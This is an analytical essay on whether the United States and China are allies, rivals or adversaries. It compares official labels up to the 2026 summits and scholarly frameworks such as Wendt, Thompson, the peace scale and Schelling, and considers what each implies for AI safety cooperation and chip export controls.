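# Allies, adversaries or something between: how to classify the US and China, and what it means for AI cooperation

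## What the question means and what each government has called the other

The United States and China are the world's two largest economies and its two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). They trade heavily, compete for military and technological advantage, and have made no promise to defend each other. Officials and scholars have argued for decades over whether they are adversaries, rivals with some common interests, or partners. This matters for AI because each government's view of the other affects what it will share, promise or believe about the safety of very capable systems.

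In late 2026, there was official support for each of the three answers. President Donald Trump spoke of "my friend" Xi and a "very special relationship" when he met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi had told a banquet in Beijing that May that the two countries "should be partners rather than rivals" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Yet US law lists China as a foreign adversary, which triggers specific restrictions even when relations are friendly. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new US curbs on AI chips among the threats to the truce between the two countries.

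### The terms

Two states are allies when a treaty obliges them to help each other militarily. The United States has such treaties with Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, among others; China has one, signed with North Korea in 1961. Looser friendly ties, called alignments or partnerships, carry no duty to fight.

An adversary is an opponent that a government expects to use its gains against that government's security. A rival competes for position and may threaten force, but accepts the other side's right to exist. The difference matters in practice when a deal would benefit both sides. A government can accept such a deal with a rival fairly easily if the terms are good, but with an adversary it has to consider what the other side will do with its share.

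In a mixed-motive relationship, two sides have both conflicting and common interests, so each gains from some agreements with the other. Two navies that contest the same waters both want to prevail, but neither wants an accidental collision to start a war. That shared interest is why the American and Chinese militaries could agree in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from Xi's visit to Washington published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes the agreement. A relationship can be mixed-motive and still fit one of the other labels. The United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries, yet they signed arms control treaties while each aimed nuclear missiles at the other.

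AI safety cooperation means joint or coordinated work to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of human control of advanced AI. It ranges from exchanging test methods to setting binding limits on what anyone may build. Countries don't have to be friends to cooperate in this sense, though some kinds of work need more trust than others.

### Allies once, aligned once

The US and China have no defence treaty with each other today. They fought on the same side in the Second World War, and Trump and Xi recalled that wartime alliance, according to the September 2026 list. But China's government at the time was Chiang Kai-shek's, which lost the civil war to the Communists and moved to Taiwan in 1949. Within two years, American and Chinese troops were fighting each other in Korea.

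The People's Republic came closest to an alliance with the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. Both governments feared the Soviet Union, whose troops had clashed with China's along their border in 1969. President Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, and full diplomatic relations followed in January 1979. Over the next decade the two shared intelligence on Soviet missile tests from listening posts in western China, and Washington sold Beijing some military equipment, but neither promised to defend the other. Washington halted the arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and the Soviet collapse in 1991 removed the common opponent that had led the two to cooperate.

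### The labels from 1997 to 2025

Since then the two governments have tried many names for their relationship. Christopher Nye traces the Chinese side of this history in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. During President Jiang Zemin's state visit in 1997, he and President Bill Clinton agreed to build a "constructive strategic partnership". The partnership was still an aim, as relations had been cold since 1989.

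George W. Bush rejected the idea of partnership while campaigning for president in 1999 and 2000, calling China a "strategic competitor" whose ambitions in Asia the United States would have to check. Beijing also backed away from the idea after American aircraft accidentally bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a US reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. By 2004, Nye notes, Chinese officials had dropped the word "partner" and spoke of a "constructive cooperative relationship".

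In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, then US deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system. He meant that China had grown rich under the existing rules of trade and security and should help uphold them. The invitation was conditional, and Washington would judge whether China had met the condition. Official language then became friendlier for a few years. A joint statement in November 2009 described a "positive, cooperative, and comprehensive relationship", and the word "partnership" returned during President Hu Jintao's visit to Washington in January 2011.

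On a visit to Washington in February 2012, months before he became China's leader, Xi proposed a more ambitious formula, a "new model of major-power relations", since usually translated as a "new type" of major-country relations. He pressed it again in 2013, defining it as no conflict, no confrontation, mutual respect and win-win cooperation. Nye reads this as a claim to equal standing with the United States. President Barack Obama's administration considered the formula but never accepted it, according to *Beijing Wrote the Script*, a critical commentary from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

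The US began describing China in harsher terms in December 2017. Trump's first National Security Strategy, published that month, grouped China with Russia as "revisionist" powers, meaning states that want to overturn the existing order, and his administration went back to calling China a strategic competitor. Vice President Mike Pence explained the reasoning the following year. In a speech reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, he said earlier administrations had opened the American economy to China in the hope that political freedom would follow, but "that hope has gone unfulfilled".

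President Joe Biden kept this view of China but left some room for joint work. In March 2021 his secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the relationship would be "competitive when it should be, collaborative when it can be ...". This was the first official American label to describe the relationship in several ways at once, depending on the issue. Biden's security strategy of October 2022 emphasized competition again, describing China as the only competitor with both the intent and the power to reshape the international order.

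Xi objected to defining the relationship by competition. In a speech in San Francisco in November 2023, he told an American audience that the fundamental question was whether the two countries were adversaries or partners, and that a government that saw the other as its primary competitor would end up with misguided policy. The definition matters in practice because, if competition defines the relationship, someone in Washington has to justify cooperation on any subject as an exception. Beijing would rather Washington had to justify refusing to cooperate.

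Trump's second-term National Security Strategy, published in December 2025, dropped great-power competition as its organising theme and treated China largely as an economic problem. It called for rebalancing trade on the basis of reciprocity and fairness, but it also made deterring a war over Taiwan a military priority.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The current label comes from Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first by an American president since 2017. Both governments announced they would build a relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control, the term means a balance in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. The two governments use it to cover far more than weapons, and their published versions differ.

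The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), refers to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" but does not define the phrase. Most of the document lists commercial results, such as an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. It calls two new boards, one for trade and one for investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

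The Chinese text leaves out fairness and reciprocity and sets out a doctrine for relations between the two countries. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says that cooperation should be the mainstay, competition should stay within proper limits, differences should be manageable, and both sides should be able to expect peace. The vision is meant to guide relations for "the next three years and beyond". The foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further in an interview that Tracking People's Daily's *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump* reprints. He said relations "should not be defined by competition" and that the "bottom line" for avoiding war was for each side to respect the other's political system, core interests and right to development, and to keep to the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982,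 which deal with Taiwan among other things.

The two governments' accounts differ most on Taiwan. Xi called it the most important issue between the countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to clashes and even conflict. The White House document doesn't mention it, as Zongyuan Zoe Liu notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, a comparison of the two accounts for the Council on Foreign Relations. Liu concludes that Washington wanted to make competition manageable enough to yield economic and political benefits, while Beijing wanted to change the terms used to describe the relationship. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of disarming North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control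 in China*.

Commentators disagree about who wrote the phrase. The German Marshall Fund commentary argues that Beijing did, and that the White House probably took it for diplomatic boilerplate. Set phrases of this kind, called *tifa* in Chinese, have exact political meanings inside the Communist Party, and foreign leaders who repeat them give Beijing a record of agreement to use later. Pekingnology's *Beijing Did Not Simply “Write the Script”*, a reply in a newsletter on Chinese affairs, is more convincing about the wording. The commentary said the two texts were the same, but they differed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had also used "strategic stability" for US-China relations months before the summit. According to the reply, Beijing added "constructive" because the term alone recalls the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and Washington then added its own condition. Trump had expressed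 much the same condition in November 2017, when he said he was working to make the relationship "a fair and reciprocal one", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump's Visit to China* (2017).

It is harder to say whether the label marks a warmer relationship. Nye considers it a downgrade because it is the first Chinese formula for these ties that leads with neither partnership nor cooperation. His best evidence is that Beijing has used the same adjectives elsewhere. Xi told Japan's prime minister in October 2025 that he sought a "constructive and stable" relationship, and a week later the two governments were in open dispute over Taiwan. Nye may give the label's wording too much weight, since Xi's own explanation of it puts cooperation first. But commentators who are not close to the optimists in either camp also see competition continuing. Ryan Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing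 isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, found that Beijing was still concentrating on its long-term position against the United States. Andrew Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, judged that the summit had left strategic competition unchanged. The Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo, quoted by Tracking People's Daily, valued the arrangement because it "wins time and space for our development".

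In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the leaders merged the two wordings and agreed on a relationship "based on respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). They did not settle what the words meant. In American trade policy, reciprocity usually refers to tariffs and market access. Wang Yi defined it, in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship* (2026), as equality between sovereign states in which neither bullies the other, and he said fairness includes refusing to seek "unilateral absolute advantage". An American export control on advanced chips, which exists to preserve an advantage, could satisfy the American reading and violate Wang's. The White House kept only its own two adjectives in the headline of its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances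 a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

### What it is, what they call it, what it permits

Arguments about these labels often confuse what the relationship is, what the governments call it and what cooperation it permits, though the three can vary separately. The relationship itself depends on conduct: treaties, military preparations, trade, and what each side does when the other is vulnerable. Its name is a diplomatic choice that the governments can revise at a summit. The cooperation it permits depends on law, domestic politics, and whether a particular agreement would leave both sides better off and able to check each other's compliance.

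On AI, what the two governments call each other has not always matched how they act. They held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, as Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) recounts. The US administration at the time called China its foremost competitor. After Trump returned to office in 2025, a second round never made it onto the agenda, and the leaders did not agree to a new dialogue until 2026. By then the official language was friendlier, but Washington was still restricting China's access to chips.

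## How scholars classify relations between states, and where this one falls

Governments can change the label they give a relationship at a single summit, so scholars of international relations classify relations between states by other evidence. They disagree about whether that should be treaties, leaders' beliefs or military confrontations. The choice can change how they classify the same two countries, and it does for parts of US-China history.

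### Promises to fight

The narrowest test is whether one state has promised to fight for another. Researchers on the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project have recorded the terms of military alliance agreements signed between 1815 and 2018, according to the QoG Institute, a Swedish research centre that redistributes the data. The *atop_alliance* manual page for peacesciencer, a statistical package, lists the five kinds of pledge they look for: defence, offence, neutrality, non-aggression and consultation.

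The QoG Institute's *Defensive Obligation* defines a defensive obligation as a state's promise of active military support when someone attacks an ally's sovereignty or territory. Its *Neutrality Obligation* counts only specific neutrality pledges, not a general promise to stay out of coalitions against the other party.

The United States and the People's Republic of China have no defence pact, so they are not allies by ATOP's definition, and they weren't in the 1980s either. In their first joint communiqué, issued in Shanghai in February 1972, each said it was not prepared to make agreements with the other aimed at third countries. From the mid-1950s until the start of 1980, Washington had a defence treaty with the government in Taiwan, directed against Beijing.

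The lack of a defence treaty between the United States and China means they are not allies, but it does not establish whether they are adversaries or something in between. The United States has no defence treaty with India either, and few people would call those two countries adversaries.

### What each side believes about the other

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Alexander Wendt classifies relations between states by how each expects the other to use violence. An enemy does not recognise the other state's right to exist independently and will not willingly limit its violence. A rival recognises that right but may still use force to win a dispute, even one over territory. Friends settle their disputes without violence and work as a team against outside threats. "Enemy" is therefore narrower than "adversary", since an adversary need not want to destroy the other state.

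Wendt argued that these beliefs change what a sensible government does. Leaders who think they face an enemy plan for the worst case, put little weight on the distant future and watch relative military power above everything else. They rarely return a cooperative gesture. Leaders who think they face a rival can take a longer view and may accept a deal in which the other side gains more, because they don't expect it to threaten their country's survival. Even a false belief can have these effects. A state that arms against an imagined enemy gives the other state a reason to arm, which seems to confirm the first state's fear.

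By Wendt's criteria, "rival" best fits the US and China today, although he did not classify the pair himself and meant the roles mainly to describe whole systems of states. Washington and Beijing have had full diplomatic relations since 1979, and neither claims a right to rule the other. Wendt also thought that hardly any modern states had good reason to treat each other as enemies, and gave North and South Korea as an exception. "Enemy" is a better fit for the period from 1949 to 1971, when Washington refused to recognise the People's Republic and backed Chiang Kai-shek's claim to govern all of China. Even then the fit is imperfect, because the United States kept the Korean War out of Chinese territory. But it did so partly for fear of drawing in the Soviet Union, and Wendt allowed that outside constraints could limit violence between enemies.

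The dispute over Taiwan can fit the "rival" label. Beijing regards the island as its own territory, so American arms sales to Taipei touch on its sovereignty, but Wendt's rivals may dispute who owns what, sometimes by force. Chinese fears for Communist Party rule are harder to reconcile with the label. After the May summit, Wang Yi listed respect for each other's political system among his conditions for avoiding war, which suggests that Beijing doesn't take that respect for granted. If Chinese leaders concluded that the United States wanted to overthrow their system, they might see an enemy while Washington saw a rival. Wendt expected such a mismatch to quickly become enmity on both sides.

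The political scientist William Thompson and his co-authors use "rival" for something harsher. Two states are strategic rivals when their leaders regard each other as competitors, threats and enemies. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, give the Cold War as the outstanding recent example. They write that it ended on the American side when Washington stopped seeing the Soviet Union as particularly competitive or threatening. According to the economics paper *Rivalries war and trade*, the classification depends on what the main decision-makers perceive and whether they expect a possible military conflict. No fighting has to occur, and dislike among ordinary citizens is not part of the test.

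Thompson and David Dreyer published a list of such rivalries in 2012, which the political scientist Steven Miller transcribed in *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*. The list records a rivalry between China and the United States from 1949 to 1972, which Thompson and Dreyer classed as both ideological and positional, meaning that the two states clashed over political systems and over rank and influence. It records no further rivalry between them until 1996, when China fired missiles near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Thompson and Dreyer classed this second rivalry as positional only, and it was still ongoing when the data ended in 2010.

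An updated edition by Thompson, Kentaro Sakuwa and Prashant Hosur Suhas covers the period up to 2020 and identifies which rival each state ranks first. By then the United States saw China as its main rival, according to peacesciencer's *Thompson et al. (2021) Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2020*, while Russia still ranked the United States first. A 2021 essay from H-Diplo/ISSF (2021), a forum for diplomatic historians, also reported that elites in both the United States and China recognised a strategic rivalry. Xi's public objection to defining the relationship by competition doesn't settle whether the two are rivals, because the classification depends on what leaders believe, and they may have reasons to say something else.

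Strategic rivals can also be allies. Greece and Turkey have both belonged to NATO since 1952, yet the 2012 list classifies them as rivals from 1955 until its data end. Whether China is an ally of the US and whether it is a rival are therefore separate questions, though China is a rival and not an ally.

### Military confrontations and unsettled disputes

Scholars developed the peace scale because research on war had paid little attention to the differences among states that were not fighting. *The Peace Scale* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl 2008) proposed five levels of relations between two states, and *Peace data* (Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos 2021) revised the classification. *Tracking the Evolution of Conflict* (Goertz, Diehl and colleagues 2023) defines the levels as follows.

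- Severe rivalry: the two see each other as enemies, have important disputes unresolved and often handle them with violence. India and Pakistan are the example.
- Lesser rivalry: the sense of threat and enmity remains, but violence is rarer and milder.
- Negative peace: the two have settled or eased their main disputes and seldom threaten each other, though they may keep war plans. Egypt and Israel have been at this level since 1989.
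- Warm peace: neither side can imagine using force against the other, and both have ways to settle disputes, as the United States and Britain have had since 1941.
- Security community: shared values and closely integrated policies are added to warm peace, as among the members of the European Union.

Goertz and colleagues classify the United States and China as being in negative peace before 1949, in severe rivalry from 1949 to 1972, and in lesser rivalry from 1972 to 2015, when their data end. They suggest that later scores would show more hostility, because the United States has since turned its strategy towards Asia and come to see China as a primary competitor.

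Their paper also turns the levels into a monthly score from 0 to 1,000. Both friendly levels start at 0, negative peace at 250, lesser rivalry at 500 and severe rivalry at 750. Military confrontations can add up to 249 points, so a run of incidents can't push a pair into the next category. To score a confrontation without deaths, the researchers grade each side's conduct from 1, for no military action, to 4, for the use of force, and multiply the two grades. The product is 4 if one state uses force and the other only protests, and 16 if both use force. They convert these products to a scale from 0 to 90. Fatal clashes score at least 100 and wars at least 170. The effect of each confrontation fades over 36 months between rivals and 12 months between friendly states. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Cuba scored 835, with 750 for severe rivalry and 85 for the crisis.

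Because of this design, only a threat, display or use of force adds points. A ban on chip exports would not raise the US-China score, and a successful AI safety dialogue would lower it only if the whole relationship moved to another level. Fewer than 1 percent of pairs change level in a given year. The measure was built to track armed conflict, so it is poorly suited to predicting technical cooperation.

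The right level for 2026 is debatable. Negative peace seems too favorable a label while Taiwan's status remains unsettled and both militaries prepare for a war over it. By the definitions, lesser rivalry still fits, since American and Chinese forces confront each other at sea and in the air but do not fight. Yet the researchers classified the United States and the Soviet Union as severe rivals from 1948 to 1989, according to Our World in Data's *Number of country-pairs with 'severe rivalry' relationship* (2025), even though the two never fought an open war. A coder who gave most weight to how far each military plans around the other could defend classifying the United States and China as severe rivals too. The peace data now run to 2020, but that series counts the pairs in each category and does not list the United States and China separately.

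### Friendly words and conflicting interests

Yan Xuetong and other researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing score how friendly two governments are on a scale from -9 to 9, adding up the weighted effects of diplomatic events month by month. The scale is divided into six bands of three points each, which are, from lowest to highest, confrontation, tension, discord, normal, good and friendly. Unlike the peace scale, it can reflect a cordial summit or a trade quarrel.

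In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Yan placed the "new type" of relationship Xi was then promoting below normal ties and only slightly above rivalry, which would be a little under zero on the Tsinghua scale. That placement is more than twelve years old, too old to serve as a current score.

Yan's explanation for the ups and downs has held up better. Yan calls the two countries "superficial friends", which means they follow a policy of pretending to be friends, according to an abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative, an American research programme. Each government talks up their common interests, although the conflicting ones are larger, then expects more support than the other will give and is disappointed. The abstract describes a sharp decline in relations that followed Obama's visit to Beijing in November 2009 and lasted until February 2010. By 2 April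 relations had recovered enough for Hu Jintao and Obama to spend an hour on the telephone discussing cooperation. Yan found the same pattern of sudden falls and quick recoveries going back to the 1990s.

Yan (2013) concluded that an openly unfriendly but stable relationship would be healthier than a false friendship, and that trust between major powers comes from cooperation and need not precede it. This bears directly on AI, where officials often treat a lack of trust as a reason not to start cooperating. False friendship may still be useful, however, because Yan (2012) had argued that there would be no cold war unless both governments gave up their superficial friendship.

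A scholar's reply, also published by the Rising Powers Initiative, accepted this picture of recurring enthusiasm and disappointment but said the theory needed more work. One difficulty is distinguishing pretence from genuinely mixed interests. Two governments that agree about avoiding a naval collision and disagree about Taiwan might sincerely praise each other in one meeting and quarrel in the next. Under the theory, they are pretending, but relations would rise and fall in much the same way if they were sincere.

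Yan (2026), in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, now expects the competition to be intense but managed, with a lower risk of direct war over the next decade and a growing contest over AI.

### Gains that both sides can share

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, classified situations by how the two sides' interests are arranged, rather than by what the sides think of each other in general. In pure conflict, or a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement can benefit both. In pure coordination, both sides want the same outcome and only have to coordinate their choices to reach it. Schelling called everything in between a mixed-motive game. He thought pure conflict was rare even in war, because both sides usually want to avoid some of the possible destruction.

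Suppose the two governments want an emergency line for AI accidents, and each prefers its own technical design. Washington values a line built to the American design at 3 and one built to the Chinese design at 2. Beijing's values are the reverse, and with no line both get 0. Each would therefore rather accept the other's design than have no line. Once they have chosen, neither gains by switching to a system the other doesn't use, so the agreement needs little enforcement.

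Reporting the accidents is harder. In a simple example, each government gets 3 points if both report their accidents and 1 if neither does. If only one reports, it gets 0 and the one that hides its accidents gets 4. Hiding is the better choice whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both governments therefore hide and get 1 each, though both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game. An agreement to report would need some way to detect hiding, or enough future dealings for each side to punish it.

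The numbers are invented, but they show why two agreements between the same governments about the same danger can need quite different terms. They leave out how much each side minds the other's gains, and a government that minded enough would treat even the emergency line as pure conflict.

### The classifications compared

Only some of these classifications have a published coding for the United States and China. For the others, the coding has to be worked out from the criteria, as the last column of the table shows.

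| Framework | What decides the category | United States and China over time | Latest value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOP | A treaty promise of military help | No defence pact with the People's Republic | Not allies, 2026 | Inferred from ATOP's definition and the treaty record |
| Wendt | Belief about the other's respect for one's right to exist and its limits on violence | Enemies, approximately, 1949–1971; in transition in the 1970s; rivals since 1979 | Rivals, 2026 | Inferred from Wendt's criteria |
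| Thompson and co-authors | Leaders see a competitor, a threat and an enemy | Strategic rivals 1949–1972 and from 1996 | China is the main US rival, 2020 | Published |
| Peace scale | Unsettled disputes, enmity and violence | Negative peace before 1949; severe rivalry 1949–1972; lesser rivalry from 1972 | Lesser rivalry, 2015 | Published |
| Yan's scale | Friendliness, from -9 to 9 | "Superficial friendship" | Below normal ties, slightly above rivalry, 2014 | Published in words |
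| Schelling | Whether both sides can gain on a given issue | Mixed-motive on most issues | Mixed-motive on most issues, 2026 | Inferred from Schelling's definition |

No published coding is recent enough to cover the American chip controls that began in October 2022, let alone the three summits of 2026, so for now there are only scholars' judgements. Pu (2026), in *Bipolarisation and Olympic-Style Competition in US-China Relations*, wrote in March that the recent calm was a way of managing risk, not reconciliation. This view agrees with Yan's forecast and with "rival" in Wendt's sense. It was published before the Beijing summit, but the dispute over chips has continued, so there is little reason to revise it.

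None of the frameworks classifies the two countries as allies, and none places them at warm peace at any time since 1949. The frameworks disagree most about the years from 1972 to 1996, when Thompson and Dreyer found no strategic rivalry but Goertz and colleagues coded a lesser rivalry throughout. Both readings are reasonable because they rest on different tests. Thompson and Dreyer looked at leaders' perceptions, and American and Chinese leaders feared the Soviet Union more than each other for most of that time. Goertz and colleagues looked at unsettled disputes and confrontations, and the dispute over Taiwan has never been settled.

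The same difference explains why a new rivalry begins on Thompson's list in 1996 while the US and China stay at the same level of the peace scale. The change in perception is probably the more informative of the two for AI cooperation, because officials decide what to share partly by asking what the other side would do with it. The unsettled dispute is at least as important for judging the risk of a clash over Taiwan.

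### One score, or one for each issue

Goertz and colleagues defend giving each pair of states a single score. This lets researchers compare pairs, follow a relationship over decades and notice when it is deteriorating. Researchers can also test whether severe rivals go to war more often than lesser ones, which they couldn't do with a separate description of every dispute.

But the paper's argument for scoring pairs of states is also an argument against giving each pair a single score. Goertz and colleagues criticise the Global Peace Index, which ranks countries by peacefulness, because a single number for a whole country hides the difference between its relations with friends and with enemies. Israel gets on well with the United States and badly with Iran, and an average of the two describes neither relationship. A single score for a pair of states can hide differences between issues in the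 same way. An average of American and Chinese policy on soybeans, Taiwan and accidents at sea would not show a negotiator what to expect on any of them.

A stronger objection is that the broad category hardly changes while cooperation does. The United States and China remained in the "lesser rivalry" category from 1972 to 2015, while their military cooperation against the Soviet Union grew and then ended. A constant category cannot explain why cooperation started or ended when it did. At most, it can show what was unlikely throughout, such as a defence treaty.

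Schelling's method avoids this because it starts from the issue, and in late 2026 the issues differ widely. Taiwan is close to pure conflict over the outcome, though both sides gain if they avoid an accidental war. Trade is a bargain in which both can profit and each wants the larger share. On advanced chips, Washington is trying to preserve a lead that Beijing wants to close, and few terms would satisfy both. Neither government gains if a failure in one of its AI systems looks like an attack. Sorting by issue also helps identify the kind of agreement each one needs, since some agreements hold once both sides accept them and others require verification.

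This approach has drawbacks. The label "mixed-motive" is not very informative by itself, because it also describes the United States and Canada. The useful information is in the particular gains and losses, which are partly a matter of judgement. An analyst who wants to find common ground can also define an issue so narrowly that only the common ground is left. For example, preventing AI accidents sounds like a shared interest. Exchanging the test results of the most capable models might prevent those accidents, but each side would also learn how far ahead or behind it was.

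Issues also affect one another in practice. The same leaders deal with Taiwan and with AI, and may stop talks on one to punish conduct on the other. Under Wendt's account, an official who already sees the other state as an enemy will read an offer to share safety tests as a trick or an attempt to gather intelligence. The two states may therefore fail to agree even on an issue where both would gain.

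Both kinds of classification are therefore useful. The possible gains on an issue show whether a deal is worth seeking and what terms it would need. The broader judgement of the relationship helps predict how much proof each government will want before it signs, and how quickly it will suspect cheating afterwards. Under these frameworks, the United States and China look like rivals with an unsettled dispute that could lead to war. They can still sign agreements, but they are unlikely to accept much without proof.

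## The view that they are adversaries

Some American analysts and officials think "rival" is too mild a word for China. They expect Beijing to use its gains from almost any deal against American security, and give more weight to what it does between summits than to what the leaders say at them. Two weeks before Xi's September visit, Harding (2026) wrote in *Xi Comes to Washington* that relations remained "structurally locked in a state of adversarial competition". Harding thought regular contact between the leaders had made the relationship more predictable but had done little to expand what it could achieve.

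Some people who hold this view think any two powers of this size would become adversaries. Others blame the aims of the Chinese Communist Party, which implies that a different government in Beijing could change the relationship.

### The structural argument

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that the structure of international politics makes great powers adversaries. He starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states to protect them, every great power has some capacity to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, each wants above all to survive, and each acts rationally to do so. He concludes that great powers fear each other, and that the safest position for a great power is to dominate its own region while keeping others from dominating theirs. The United States achieved this in the Americas. If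 China grows strong enough, he expects it to try to push American forces out of Asia and Washington to try to stop it.

The argument applies even if neither side wants a war. A democratic China would have the same reasons as a communist one to fear American bases near its coast. Friendly intentions provide little reassurance, because a new leader can abandon them and still have the missiles.

The best reply is that uncertainty comes in degrees. The US can't be certain of Britain's intentions, yet it doesn't plan for war with it. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who shares many of Mearsheimer's premises, argues that states can learn about each other from actions that a would-be conqueror would avoid, such as accepting limits on the weapons needed for conquest. He also argues that seeking dominance can make a state less safe, because others arm against it.

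Glaser's second point draws on the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. One state's defensive steps make another less secure, the other responds in kind, and two states that want only safety end up in an arms race. Jervis thought the dilemma was mildest when defence was easier than attack and each side could tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because the same cluster of chips can help a hospital read scans or search for flaws in the software that runs a power grid, and an outside observer can't easily tell which it is doing. So even readers who prefer Jervis's account to Mearsheimer's have some reason to be pessimistic about AI.

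### The argument from Chinese aims

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, studied Communist Party documents, leaders' speeches and memoirs for *The Long Game* (2021). He concludes that Beijing has pursued a strategy to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War, and that it changed methods whenever its estimate of American power changed.

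After the Tiananmen killings, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, Chinese leaders saw the United States as their main threat and quietly tried to weaken its power in Asia. They bought submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships away, and put off building aircraft carriers. After the financial crisis of 2008 they judged the United States weaker and began building a regional order of their own, with carriers, development loans and new institutions. Doshi dates a third, global phase from about 2016, when Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Trump's first election persuaded them that the West was in decline.

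David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Does China Want?* (2025). They examined some 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and found that the government is concerned mostly with its own stability, borders and foreign trade, and has no plan to replace the United States. The two studies use much the same kind of evidence, which suggests that party language can't settle the question. Even if China's aims are limited, the two countries might be no less adversarial, since the aims Kang and his colleagues identify include Taiwan, which the United States arms.

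Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman who led the House committee on China, drew the strongest policy conclusion in the 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay *No Substitute for Victory*. They argued that Washington should try to win the competition, as Ronald Reagan did against the Soviet Union, because managing it only gives Beijing time. Winning would mean that China's rulers gave up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and that Chinese people felt free to look for a less repressive form of government. They proposed raising American military spending from about 3 percent of national income to 4 or 5 percent, cutting economic dependence on China and accepting more friction. They said this did not require war or forcible regime change.

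Doshi was among those who replied in the same magazine, and he defended managed competition. His position shows that someone can believe China wants to displace the United States without seeking victory over it. Seeking victory could also create the hostility that its supporters assume already exists, because Chinese officials who already fear for Communist Party rule are unlikely to be much reassured by a promise to undermine it peacefully.

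### The evidence of conduct

After the May summit, Harding predicted that China would keep hacking American infrastructure, harassing Taiwan and building up its military whatever the leaders had agreed. Harding also accused China of industrial espionage, coercing US allies and smuggling chips. There is good public evidence for much of this. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had gained hidden access to American power, water, transport and communications networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. In August, the FBI and the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned about another China-linked group, QTFY, which they said targeted military and critical infrastructure. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 by mid-2024.

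The US acted on some of its complaints even while preparing for the friendly summit in May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* reported that the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. It also reported that officials hostile to China were trying to undercut the case for warmer relations, so the timing of these actions partly reflects an argument inside the US government.

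The usual reply is that the United States does many of the same things. The NSA broke into the servers of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, according to documents Edward Snowden leaked. Allies also spy on each other, so espionage is weak evidence that two states are adversaries. Hidden access to a water system is stronger evidence, because it offers little useful intelligence but could be used to do great damage. Chinese planners can describe their military build-up as catching up, since the United States spent roughly three times as much as China on its military in 2024, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates, and has some 3,700 nuclear warheads. It is harder for them to present their position on Taiwan as defensive, because Beijing refuses to rule out taking the island by force.

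### Chip controls

The United States treats China most openly as an adversary in its controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales to China of chipmaking tools and the chips used to train large AI models. It gave mainly military reasons, including the use of such chips to design weapons and speed up battlefield decisions.

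The first rule applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and relied on computing performance. From November 2023, the rules also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, added controls on the weights of some advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

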